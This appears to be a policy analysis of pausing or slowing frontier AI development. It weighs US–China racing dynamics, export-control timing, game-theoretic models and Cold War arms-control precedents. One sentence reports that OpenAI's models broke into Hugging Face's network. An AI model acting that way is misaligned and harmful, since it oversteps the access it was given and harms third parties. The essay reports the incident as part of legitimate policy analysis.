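| Altman and Brockman's limits | How far AI may exceed human ability | When companies agree on standards | No specific Chinese step required |

The bill and the waiting period would bind American companies whatever China did. The bill would also make it US policy to use export controls to stop superintelligence from being developed anywhere. Beijing might therefore see the bill as both an offer to stop racing and a threat.

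### The case against slowing down alone

If the United States stopped and China did not, a nine-month American lead would disappear in nine months, assuming both had been moving at the same pace. The most capable AI would then belong to a government that Washington cannot inspect and that may take fewer precautions. The danger of an accident would remain, because it depends on the most advanced system anywhere. American defenders would also have weaker tools against cyberattacks from that system. The United States would have lost revenue and influence without making the world safer, and it might never regain the lead.

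The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill could easily last longer than nine months. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after President Bush signed the law creating it in 2002, but it mostly combined existing agencies. A department for AI would have to hire scarce specialists, write rules on a subject experts disagree about, and probably defend them in court.

Amodei argued early in 2026 that if companies in democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would keep going. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, notes that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would support slowing down if others did too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem between companies, none of which can slow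 down alone without losing ground to the others.

Anthropic's policy shows how hard it can be to keep a promise to stop. In 2023 the company committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up, a promise the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders quoted in a letter to AI companies. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider delaying mainly when it was in the lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

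Kaplan's argument is strongest for a company in the middle of the field, since its competitors can take its place within weeks. A government can bind all its companies at once, so none of them gains from another's restraint. But rival countries could still gain from that country's restraint. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and opposed what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

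Some of the people who make this argument profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of a race with China, including through a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, addressed to Trump in January 2025. Their financial interest is a reason to check their claims about how close China is, but the objection's merit depends on whether China would continue and how long the American lead would last if it did.

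### How much of its lead can the United States spend?

A country that leads in AI can slow down for a while and still be ahead. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer on China is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten chip controls, including the MATCH Act. Anthropic has also argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of advanced AI.

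Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses his group's model to estimate that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle estimates from very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

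If China kept its present pace, a two-month delay would reduce a nine-month lead to about seven months, a loss the United States could tolerate. But Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His waiting period would provide only a fraction of that time, and a full year would use up the whole lead. Lifland thinks the world needs many years, so he considers an agreement with China necessary.

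Anthropic's voluntary steps are smaller still. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

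Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both could be right, because a late product can lose a company customers even if its researchers keep working while they wait for pretraining to start. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, because it would interrupt the research itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of models before AI becomes extremely dangerous. Six waits of 14 days come to only 84 days, and he considers the offer hopelessly inadequate.

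The waiting period could also shrink the United States' lead by more than these estimates suggest. It would restrict how a developer uses its own model, but would not necessarily stop the developer from selling it. A Chinese company that got access during the wait could use the model for AI research, or train another model on its answers, while the American company that built it could not. Delaying the release as well would prevent this but would cost more revenue.

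### Would China race less?

Another reply to the objection is that China might slow down too, because it would have either less reason or less ability to race.

How China would respond to an American pause depends on why it is racing. If its leaders mainly fear American superintelligence, a pause would ease that fear. If they want economic growth, military power or independence from American technology, they would still want advanced AI. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that it is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

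A pause would be more believable than a speech because it would require the United States to give something up. But Chinese officials would need a way to tell a real pause from one that continued the work in secret, just as Soviet officials did when Nixon gave up biological weapons. They might also suspect that the United States wanted to freeze the race while it was ahead. Some Americans are suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks why the industry should police itself.

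The second possibility is that Chinese developers depend on American progress. *America First* suggests that if foreign models largely follow what American companies release, those companies could slow their releases together and keep their lead. It calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. Z.AI's next model was delayed partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which is some evidence of dependence. But Chinese developers also do original research, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much they would slow down if American companies did.

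This argument works best for a slowdown in releases, which may do little about the main danger. *America First* notes that companies could release models more slowly while still making fast progress internally. Chinese companies would then have less to copy, but the risk of an accident inside an American company would remain. In one such accident, OpenAI's models broke into the network of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

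### China's position

China already accepts some delay to its own AI companies. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to go through a security assessment and register their algorithms. This weakens the claim that any regulation would make the United States the only country slowing its companies down. But the Chinese reviews largely concern political content and services offered to the public. They do not stop a company from training a more capable model or using it internally, which Amodei's waiting period and the Sanders–Casar bill would restrict.

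Beijing has also shown some interest in international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. This was a year before the American slowdown proposals, so it cannot have been a response to them. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline could help contain an accident, but it does not limit what either country builds.

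There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has changed its plans because of any of the four. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, a month after Amodei's first essay, and the delays that it and Z.AI expect have other causes. Chinese officials have not clearly responded to the specific American limits either.

That silence is weak evidence of how China would react to an actual slowdown. Beijing had no reason to make concessions in return for a bill that was unlikely to pass, or for a 14-day wait that Anthropic could end at any time. It also had little reason to speed up, since American companies were still developing AI very quickly.

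### Why each side waits for the other

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economics working paper from MIT and Columbia, models two firms developing the same dangerous technology. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Developing the technology can also cause a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how advanced the leading firm is. Either firm can stop at any time and keep earning money from what it has already built, but it can never restart. The risk ends only when both have stopped.

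At first both firms continue because progress raises their profits faster than it raises the danger. If another month of work would permanently raise a firm's profits by 2 per cent and carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the firm continues. Once the chance of disaster reaches 3 per cent a month, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the danger outweighs the gain. The first to stop knows that its rival will notice, and the rival has little to gain from risking further development once its competitor has stopped.

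A delay before the rival notices makes stopping first much less attractive, because the firm that stopped meanwhile falls further behind and still faces the risk of disaster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current profit per period. If both race forever, the expected value is only about 1.2 times that profit, because disaster is likely to come soon. Stopping alone without the rival ever noticing is worth about 0.7 times that profit, so each firm would rather race than be the only one to stop.

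In the example, if a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to learn that its rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing only its own plan. This threshold depends on numbers chosen for illustration and is not an estimate for AI. With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but they stop too late because each prefers to stop second and earn extra profit before its rival's stop is confirmed. When detection is fast, this extra racing shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

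### How faster monitoring can make things worse

So far each firm has assumed that its rival is willing to stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops. This creates a problem for an agreement to stop on the same day, because a firm could secretly continue until it had proof that its rival had stopped.

When monitoring is slow, waiting to see whether a rival will stop is dangerous because the firm has to keep racing for a long time before it finds out. Faster monitoring makes waiting less dangerous, so both firms may wait and neither stops. If monitoring becomes faster still, a firm can stop first without much risk, because a rival that is willing to stop will soon see this and follow.

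The table shows what happens in the paper's example when each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop.

| Average delay in seeing a stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 periods | Willing firms stop together at once, or race until disaster |
| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods | Both firms always race until disaster |
| Less than about 0.6 periods | Willing firms can stop, and the chance that both race forever has an upper limit |

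Halving the delay from three periods to one and a half would therefore eliminate the chance that the firms stop together. Even with instant detection, two firms willing to stop could still race forever up to about 30 per cent of the time at this level of trust, according to the paper's formula. If one firm is the type that never stops, monitoring cannot prevent the disaster.

An 8 per cent chance that the rival is willing to stop can be enough in this example because disaster comes very quickly, so racing is worth little and a firm loses little by betting that its rival will stop. If the disaster rate were 40 per cent lower and the average delay were two periods, the same formulas imply that firms would always race unless each thought its rival was at least 38 per cent likely to be willing to stop. With the same delay but the original disaster rate, the figure would be about 9 per cent. Agreement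 about how dangerous AI is may therefore matter as much as the ability to watch each other.

The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would help detect sooner when an American company broke a commitment to slow down, and he calls them the key step for verifying any such commitment. They would help much less between the United States and China unless each government admitted evaluators the other trusted. The nuclear powers of 1958 could detect large atmospheric tests from a distance, but a training run inside a data centre looks much like other heavy computing.

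### What the model leaves out for states

Fudenberg and Koh model firms and suggest only in a footnote that their results may also apply to rival states such as the United States and China. The most important difference is that states can restart, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear testing in 1961. An election could end an American AI pause. Being able to restart makes stopping first less risky, because a state can resume if its rival continues, but it also makes the rival's stop less reassuring. Fudenberg and Koh leave this problem for future work.

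The firms in the model also have the same payoffs, start level and move at the same speed. The United States is ahead and has more computing power, so it can wait longer for a reply than China could if their positions were reversed. It can also use export controls to slow its rival, whereas the firms in the model can only continue or stop. Because of that limit, the model does not directly cover Amodei's waiting period, which would slow development without ending it.

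Governments care about more than profit. A state that fell behind might fear military defeat, which could make stopping alone much worse than in the model. But states can negotiate over trade and security at the same time, so one could compensate the other for stopping. The United States and China also each have several AI developers, and a government may not know what all of its own companies are doing.

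The model supports the narrower conclusion that a unilateral stop may achieve nothing if the rival cannot verify it, even if both sides would rather stop. It does not show whether an actual pause would succeed, because nobody knows the real payoffs and risk or how likely China is to reciprocate.

### Could a coming limit speed up American development?

Announcing a domestic limit in advance gives American developers time to act before it takes effect. A company could start a large training run early if it expected a ban on them, or release a new model early if it expected to need approval later. Companies could also order more chips if they thought the rule would exempt data centres already under construction. The announcement would then cause a burst of the work the limit was meant to prevent, and Chinese officials might take that as proof that the United States was not serious.

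How much a company would gain by rushing depends on whether the rule exempted earlier work. The Sanders–Casar bill would weaken the incentive to rush, because its new department would monitor models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company that finished a model just before the pause could not count on keeping it unchanged. The waiting period might encourage more rushing if it applied only to models that finished training after the law took effect. Companies might also split a large improvement into several small ones, so that no model was "significantly" more capable than the last. Limits based on perplexity could have a similar effect if regulators set them relative to the best existing model, since a company could raise the limit by improving its own model first.

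Companies could also move computing time from customers to training. Suppose, for example, that a company normally uses 40 per cent of its chips for training and 60 per cent to serve customers. If it expected a limit in three months and raised training's share to 60 per cent, it would complete four and a half months' worth of training before the limit began. It would also lose a third of its capacity to serve customers, so it would do this only if it thought the limit was likely and would last.

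These are inferences from incentives, and there is no public evidence that an American developer brought forward a training run, a chip order or a release because of the 2026 proposals. The release of Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill is very weak evidence, because a large company prepares a release for weeks and the bill was not close to passing. The clearest reported changes were slowdowns, with Anthropic delaying its next pretraining run and OpenAI pausing some of its work after the Hugging Face incident.

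Those two decisions are a poor test of how companies would respond to a binding rule, because both companies chose the timing themselves and neither faced a deadline. Most leading developers were also already training models about as fast as their chips allowed, so they would have had little room to speed up. Companies would have a stronger incentive to rush if a bill gained enough support to pass. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing, so companies may take the next proposal more seriously.

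## What the cases show about the order of steps

The warning rivals had in these nine cases ranged from none to about a year, and some rivals could do far more with the time than others. The first table counts warning time from the first credible signal where that date is reasonably clear, and otherwise from the official announcement.

| Case | Kind | Notice | What the rival could store | Time to find a substitute |
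|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Self-restraint | 70 days | Test results | Does not apply |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Self-restraint | None | Nothing | Does not apply |
| US rule on exports to China, 2007 | Denial | 11 months | Machines and parts | Unknown |
| ZTE and Huawei, 2018–2020 | Denial | None for ZTE; a year for Huawei's own chip designs | Chips and machines | Incomplete at YMTC after five years |
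| Chipmaking tools and memory, 2022–2024 | Denial | 7 to 11 months for Dutch machines, 4 for memory | Machines, parts and memory | Incomplete, especially in lithography |
| AI chips and rented computing, 2022–2026 | Denial | None to 31 days officially, often months in practice | Chips, but not computing time | Incomplete after four years |
| Rare earths, 2010 and 2025 | Denial, by China | 11 months in 2010, up to 8 weeks in 2025 | Metals and magnets | A few years to use less; over 15 to replace Chinese refining |
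| Directive on Anthropic's models, 2026 | Denial | None | The models' answers | Weaker models were available at once |
| Proposals to slow American AI, 2026 | Self-restraint | No start date | Nothing | Does not apply |

The second table covers what followed. Confidence is lower where the rival may have had the same plans already.

| Case | Rival's response | Cost to the restricting state | Confidence that the announcement caused the response |
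|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | A burst of Soviet tests, then a halt of almost three years | Slower to resume in 1961 | Moderate |
| Biological weapons | A much larger Soviet programme | Little military loss | Low |
| 2007 rule | More Chinese patents on the controlled goods | Lost exports | Low for the draft, moderate for the final rule |
| ZTE and Huawei | Stockpiling and a search for non-American tools | Lost sales, some of them by allies | Fairly high for YMTC, moderate for Huawei |
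| Tools and memory | Early buying, and a ban on metal exports | About $1 billion a year in sales to listed customers | Fairly high for part of the buying |
| AI chips | Early orders, then reluctance to buy the H200 | A $4.5 billion charge at Nvidia | Moderate |
| Rare earths | Inventions abroad that used less; a truce in 2025 | A lost trade case, but little lost refining business | Moderate |
| Anthropic directive | Rival developers advertised their models | 18 days without the models, and some lost trust | High for the advertising, very low for the models |
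| Slowdown proposals | None visible | A delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next training run | No response to explain |

Early buying was heaviest for goods that keep their value, such as lithography machines. Test results stay useful even longer, so weapons laboratories had good reason to hurry their tests in 1958. Advance notice helps users of a service, such as rented computing, much less because they depend on the supplier to keep providing it.

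Surprise limits stockpiling, but it shifts much of the harm to the restricting state's own companies, customers and allies. The sudden H20 ban of April 2025 left Nvidia with billions of dollars' worth of chips that few customers outside China wanted. A few months' notice would have saved Nvidia most of that money, but only by letting it sell the chips to the customers Washington wanted to block. The June 2026 directive cut off American users as well as foreign ones.

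A chip ban stops shipments whatever the buyer believes, but self-restraint changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival can see it and thinks it is genuine. Soviet officials who thought American biological weapons research had moved elsewhere had no reason to slow down their own. A rule that takes effect overnight may therefore work well for cutting off supplies but poorly for starting a mutual slowdown.

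### Timing a denial control

A government can agree on a control with its allies before publishing it, so that the rival cannot switch to another supplier. This works best when very few countries make the product and they act early. The Dutch government kept extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines out of China from the start, so Chinese chipmakers never had any to stockpile. But talks leak and each ally needs its own law, so Chinese buyers had most of 2023 to order other Dutch machines. An informal freeze on new orders during the talks would help, though toolmakers would have to give up sales before any law required it.

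Consultation can be much shorter when the allies do not have to change their own laws. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study by Bidgood and Revill (2026) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes one example, President George H. W. Bush's 1991 cuts in short-range nuclear weapons. Bush phoned the leaders of Britain, France and Germany and the head of NATO on 27 September, and announced the cuts on television that evening.

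Putting a rule into force immediately and taking comments afterwards gives companies almost no official notice. BIS did this with its remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January. Existing data centres have until 17 February to get a licence, so BIS will have about four weeks after comments close to correct the rule before that deadline. The danger is that an error stays in force, as happened with the 2022 chip rule, where BIS took a year to fix a badly chosen threshold. For the remote-access rule, Morrison Foerster suggest that companies comment on the computing threshold and on how BIS adds linked sites together, which largely determine whom the rule covers.

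A government that can't avoid giving notice can still make late orders worthless by allowing deliveries only on orders placed before the announcement. The Huawei rule of May 2020 was stricter, because it let foreign chipmakers ship only chips already in production. In the earlier toy example of denial, a substitute took five years and the rival tripled its purchases during six months' notice, so the control constrained the rival for 3.5 years. A cut-off that held the rival to its normal rate of buying would have extended this to 4.5 years. But a cut-off doesn't affect orders placed before the announcement, and TSMC had increased production of Huawei's base-station chip months earlier.

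Licences for existing users reduce the harm to people the government did not mean to hurt. The 2023 licence for American and allied toolmakers is the best example, because it excluded production directed by Chinese companies. A similar exemption for Americans and close allies would have avoided some of the disruption in June 2026, provided Anthropic could identify them. However, users ask for more time and often get it, as when BIS extended Huawei's temporary licence five times.

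### Making self-restraint safer

In 1986, Congress stopped tests of anti-satellite weapons through a conditional restriction that expired automatically. The Soviet Union had promised in 1983 not to be the first to put such weapons in space, but the Reagan administration carried out a test in 1985. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, explain that Congress then imposed a one-year cutoff of funds for tests against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union continued its own restraint. Congress kept the arrangement in one form or another until 1995. Critics had to trust Moscow for only a year at a time, because testing could resume if Congress did nothing.

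A rival can plan around a known end date. The Soviet government complained of this in 1958, when the United States offered to halt nuclear testing for one year. A strict condition can also end a useful halt over a small breach. The 1958 moratorium continued only because Eisenhower chose not to act on two Soviet tests conducted after it began.

Keeping the ability to resume limits the loss if the other side cheats. The Soviet Union benefited most from this ability in 1961, when it had a test site ready and the United States needed more than seven months to return to atmospheric testing. But a state that stays ready to resume may look as if it plans to. Bidgood and Revill recommend costly steps that are hard to reverse because such steps are more convincing.

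Bush's 1991 cuts suggest a way around this conflict. He began by bringing weapons home. Bunn and Holloway point out that he could have reversed this step if Moscow had not responded satisfactorily. Destroying the warheads could come later. An AI developer could similarly pause training while keeping its chips and staff, and give up computing capacity only after its rival had paused too.

When monitoring is in place first, each side can check the other's restraint. In 1967 President Johnson proposed that both superpowers hold back on missile defences, and in 1968 Moscow agreed to negotiate. American satellites showed that work on a new site near Moscow had stopped when it was two-thirds complete, so Washington did not have to rely on Soviet promises.

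AI is harder to monitor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Cloud companies already record which chips their customers use and for how long. Software has used such data to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to hide the training. Infrared images can reveal a secret data centre by its heat, but they can't show whether it is training a model or doing other computing work, such as weather forecasting.

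Meters inside the chips would provide better evidence, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become common. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults and did not protect them against tampering. Ansari also warns against waiting too long, because new hardware rules are easiest to introduce while only a few companies make advanced chips. China's efforts to build its own chip industry could shorten that period.

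The remaining tool is to notify the rival privately. In a letter of 28 July 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told President Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing on 6 August. He announced the halt publicly the next day. American officials dismissed it as propaganda, and the United States carried out more than 20 tests during the 19 months it lasted. In 1991, an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in the morning, and Bush phoned him later that day, before going on television. Gorbachev, by contrast, responded with cuts of his own eight days later.

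Bidgood and Revill sensibly conclude that states should discuss such steps privately before announcing them, but the private notice was even shorter in 1991 than in 1985, so it cannot explain much of the difference between the two cases. Their account contains better explanations. In 1985 the United States was building up its nuclear forces, and some officials believed the Soviet Union had rushed through extra tests before it halted testing. By 1991 both build-ups had largely ended, relations were much warmer and the Soviet government was short of money. One Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save about 11 billion roubles.

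Longer private contact has more support. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded every successful conditional step in the 1960s after the Cuban missile crisis. But private notice of a denial control mostly gives the rival time to stockpile, unless the real aim is to win a concession.

### Osgood's scheme of small concessions

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for a state to start reducing tension without an agreement, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. The state announces a small concession, invites its rival to respond in some form and then does what it promised. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), each step should be small enough not to endanger the state but clear enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the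 rival responds, the next step can be bigger.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes Osgood's ground rules. The rival should not be able to predict a step before its announcement, and the steps should cover several fields, such as science and trade as well as weapons. The state should also keep taking steps for "a considerable time period" even if the rival does not respond at first. This makes GRIT different from tit-for-tat, in which a state makes one cooperative move and then copies its rival's moves.

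Supporters often cite Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear testing, which he announced in a speech in June 1963. Five days later, Khrushchev ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers, and the two governments soon agreed on a hotline. By autumn the exchange had stalled. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni attributed this to fear in Washington that hopes were too high, objections from West Germany and the approaching election year.

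It is also doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center article says he was familiar with the book, and Bidgood, in an earlier article on GRIT, notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy sent by a man in Michigan. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later, and that Kennedy had planned no steps beyond the speech. The Belfer Center article counts the two governments' later cuts in troops and in the production of bomb material as part of the same success, but Bunn and Holloway classify those cuts as conditional steps that came out of private talks.

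Bunn and Holloway treat three of their nine cases as examples of GRIT, with mixed results. Khrushchev cut Soviet forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961, and the United States offered nothing in return. Gorbachev's cut of 500,000 troops, announced in 1988, had more important long-term results than any other case they studied, but it also angered Soviet conservatives, many of whom supported the coup against him in 1991. The third case was Bush's withdrawal of nuclear weapons. Most of the other successes were conditional, which gave leaders some protection from critics at home.

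Lindskold and Collins tested GRIT in a laboratory experiment, *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (1978). In it, 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. A programmed opponent using GRIT produced more cooperation than one that played tit-for-tat, one that made deceitful announcements, or one that cooperated half the time. The difference disappeared near the end, when all four opponents cooperated consistently. This is decent evidence that announcing a friendly intention and then keeping to it helps, but people in a laboratory game risk far less than governments do.

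Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, examined monthly records of Soviet and American behaviour from 1948 to 1989. Soviet policy became more cooperative around the time Gorbachev took power, and they found no additional effect from his unilateral offers. This counts less against Osgood than it appears to, because they measured Soviet cooperation, whereas Osgood's main prediction was about how the other side would respond.

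Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, argued in the 1960s that GRIT assumed a rival willing and able to follow. He also thought its supporters underestimated fear at home, for example among arms workers whose jobs depended on the Cold War. Bidgood cites the further objection that the temptation to cheat grows as the steps get bigger, and that GRIT cannot ensure that a rival who kept small promises will keep large ones. Osgood's 1980 revision put more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first.

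Both problems would arise with AI. A rival might match a small step, such as Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model in its research, and still refuse a year-long pause. The rival would also have to know that the step had been taken, and Chinese officials have no obvious way to check whether Anthropic keeps its promise.

### One AI policy in three orders

Suppose a state leads its rival in AI by nine months. It fears an accident and wants to slow its own development for a year without losing the lead. It can also cut off the rival's supply of advanced chips. This example covers two years and makes these assumptions:

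- Both sides normally make one month of progress per month, and the leader makes half that during its slowdown.
- The rival needs five years to make equally good chips, and buys at three times its normal rate once it expects a cutoff.
- A chip shortage makes the rival a fifth slower.
- Monitoring takes a year to prepare, and then two months to show whether the rival has slowed down.

The leader could announce first and then negotiate. It says that the chip control and its own slowdown will both begin in a year, and offers talks. If the rival agrees to slow down too, the leader drops the chip control. If the rival refuses, both measures go ahead, but by then the rival has stored two extra years' worth of chips. The control will bind for only two years (5 − 3 × 1), both after the period in the example. Meanwhile, the leader loses half a month of its lead in each month of the slowdown, or six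 months in all.

The leader could instead restrict at once and explain later. With no time to stockpile, the rival is short of chips for the full five years. In the first two years, the rival makes 19.2 months of progress (0.8 × 24) and the leader makes 18, so the lead shrinks by only 1.2 months.

The leader could instead spend the first year preparing monitoring, leave the chips alone, and then slow down on condition that the rival does too. If the rival refuses, the leader finds out after two months and returns to full speed, losing one month of its lead.

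| Order | Rival's reaction | Progress the leader forgoes | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce, then negotiate | Agrees to slow down | 6 months | 9 months |
| Announce, then negotiate | Refuses | 6 months | 3 months |
| Restrict at once, then explain | Slows by a fifth for lack of chips | 6 months | 7.8 months |
| Restrict at once, then explain | Makes up for the shortage with extra effort | 6 months | 3 months |
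| Prepare monitoring, then offer conditional restraint | Agrees to slow down | 6 months | 9 months |
| Prepare monitoring, then offer conditional restraint | Refuses | 1 month | 8 months |

A leader that cares most about keeping its lead should prepare monitoring first, because it is still eight months ahead after a refusal. A leader that cares most about slowing down may prefer either of the other orders, because a refusal under conditional restraint ends the slowdown almost immediately.

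The ranking is most sensitive to the assumption about how a sudden chip cutoff affects the rival's pace. Suppose the leader values a month of forgone progress as much as a month of lead, and so can add the last two columns. Restricting at once then scores 13.8 if the shortage slows the rival by a fifth. Conditional restraint scores 15 if the rival agrees and 9 if it refuses, so it does better on average only if the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to agree.

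If extra effort cancels out the shortage, restricting at once scores only 9, and conditional restraint is at least as good whatever the chance of agreement. With a 50 per cent chance of agreement, the surprise cutoff is better than conditional restraint only if it slows the rival by more than an eighth. If the cutoff provokes the rival into going 20 per cent faster than before, the rival finishes almost two months ahead.

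There is little evidence on what that number would be. Moonshot's fear of waiting twice as long between releases suggests a large slowdown, but that is one company's worst case. Beijing could also direct scarce chips to its strongest developers, which would reduce the effect.

Another important assumption is that monitoring would take a year to set up. Cloud records and power data might be ready by then, at least where companies cooperate. If either government insisted on meters inside the chips, Ansari's estimates imply a wait of five and a half to eight years, and the leader would not slow down at all during the period considered here. Slow detection would also shrink the lead. If the leader took 12 months to notice a refusal, it would finish only three months ahead, the same as after failed talks.

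The example also leaves out how a threat affects the rival's willingness to agree. The rare-earth truce of 2025 suggests that a restriction set to take effect later can help produce a deal. If a pending chip control made agreement much more likely, announcing first would look better than it does in the table.

### Objections to secrecy and surprise

Several of these tools depend on keeping companies, legislators and the public uninformed until the last moment, which weakens consent and makes legal mistakes more likely. No other agency reviewed the June 2026 directive before it took effect, and a lawsuit over it ended without a ruling once customers got their access back. A confidential review by other agencies and a few members of Congress would catch some errors without warning the rival, but it would not give the public a say.

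Bunn and Holloway were interested in unilateral steps partly because the American and Russian legislatures were slow to approve treaties. Bush, for example, needed no Senate vote to bring weapons home. But such steps create no legal obligation, so the next leader can drop them, and a rival may therefore discount them. Slowing private AI companies this way would be hard, because a binding limit would probably need a law.

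A restriction can also look more hostile when it comes as a surprise. A government that learns of it from the news may have to respond before it knows how far the measure goes, and officials who already expected the worst will be more persuasive. China's behaviour only partly fits this. In December 2024 it retaliated within a day of the memory controls, despite months of warning. In November 2026 it extended its truce on metals about a week after a chip rule that had come with only a few days' official notice. The state of wider negotiations probably mattered more than the length of the warning.

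The case for giving notice is stronger when a state is restricting itself. Bidgood and Revill found no sign that the United States had discussed its 1969 renunciation of biological weapons with the Soviet Union beforehand. Earlier talks might have let Soviet officials ask for evidence, though the talks would also have had to overcome the false reports that American intelligence was feeding those officials.

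When a government restricts one product at a time, its earlier rules can indicate what it will restrict next, even if it announces none of them in advance. Morrison Foerster describes American controls on advanced computing as expanding "in fits and starts" since October 2022, but with a clear long-term direction. Chinese companies could therefore often guess the next target.

Suppose a state restricts five related products, one a year, each without warning. If the rival starts work on all five substitutes after the first rule, and each takes five years to develop, the last control binds for only one year, even if the rival has stockpiled nothing. Restricting all five products on the first day would have made every control bind for five years. But the government would have to know from the start which products mattered, and a rule that broad would cost its companies more sales and be harder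 for allies to accept.
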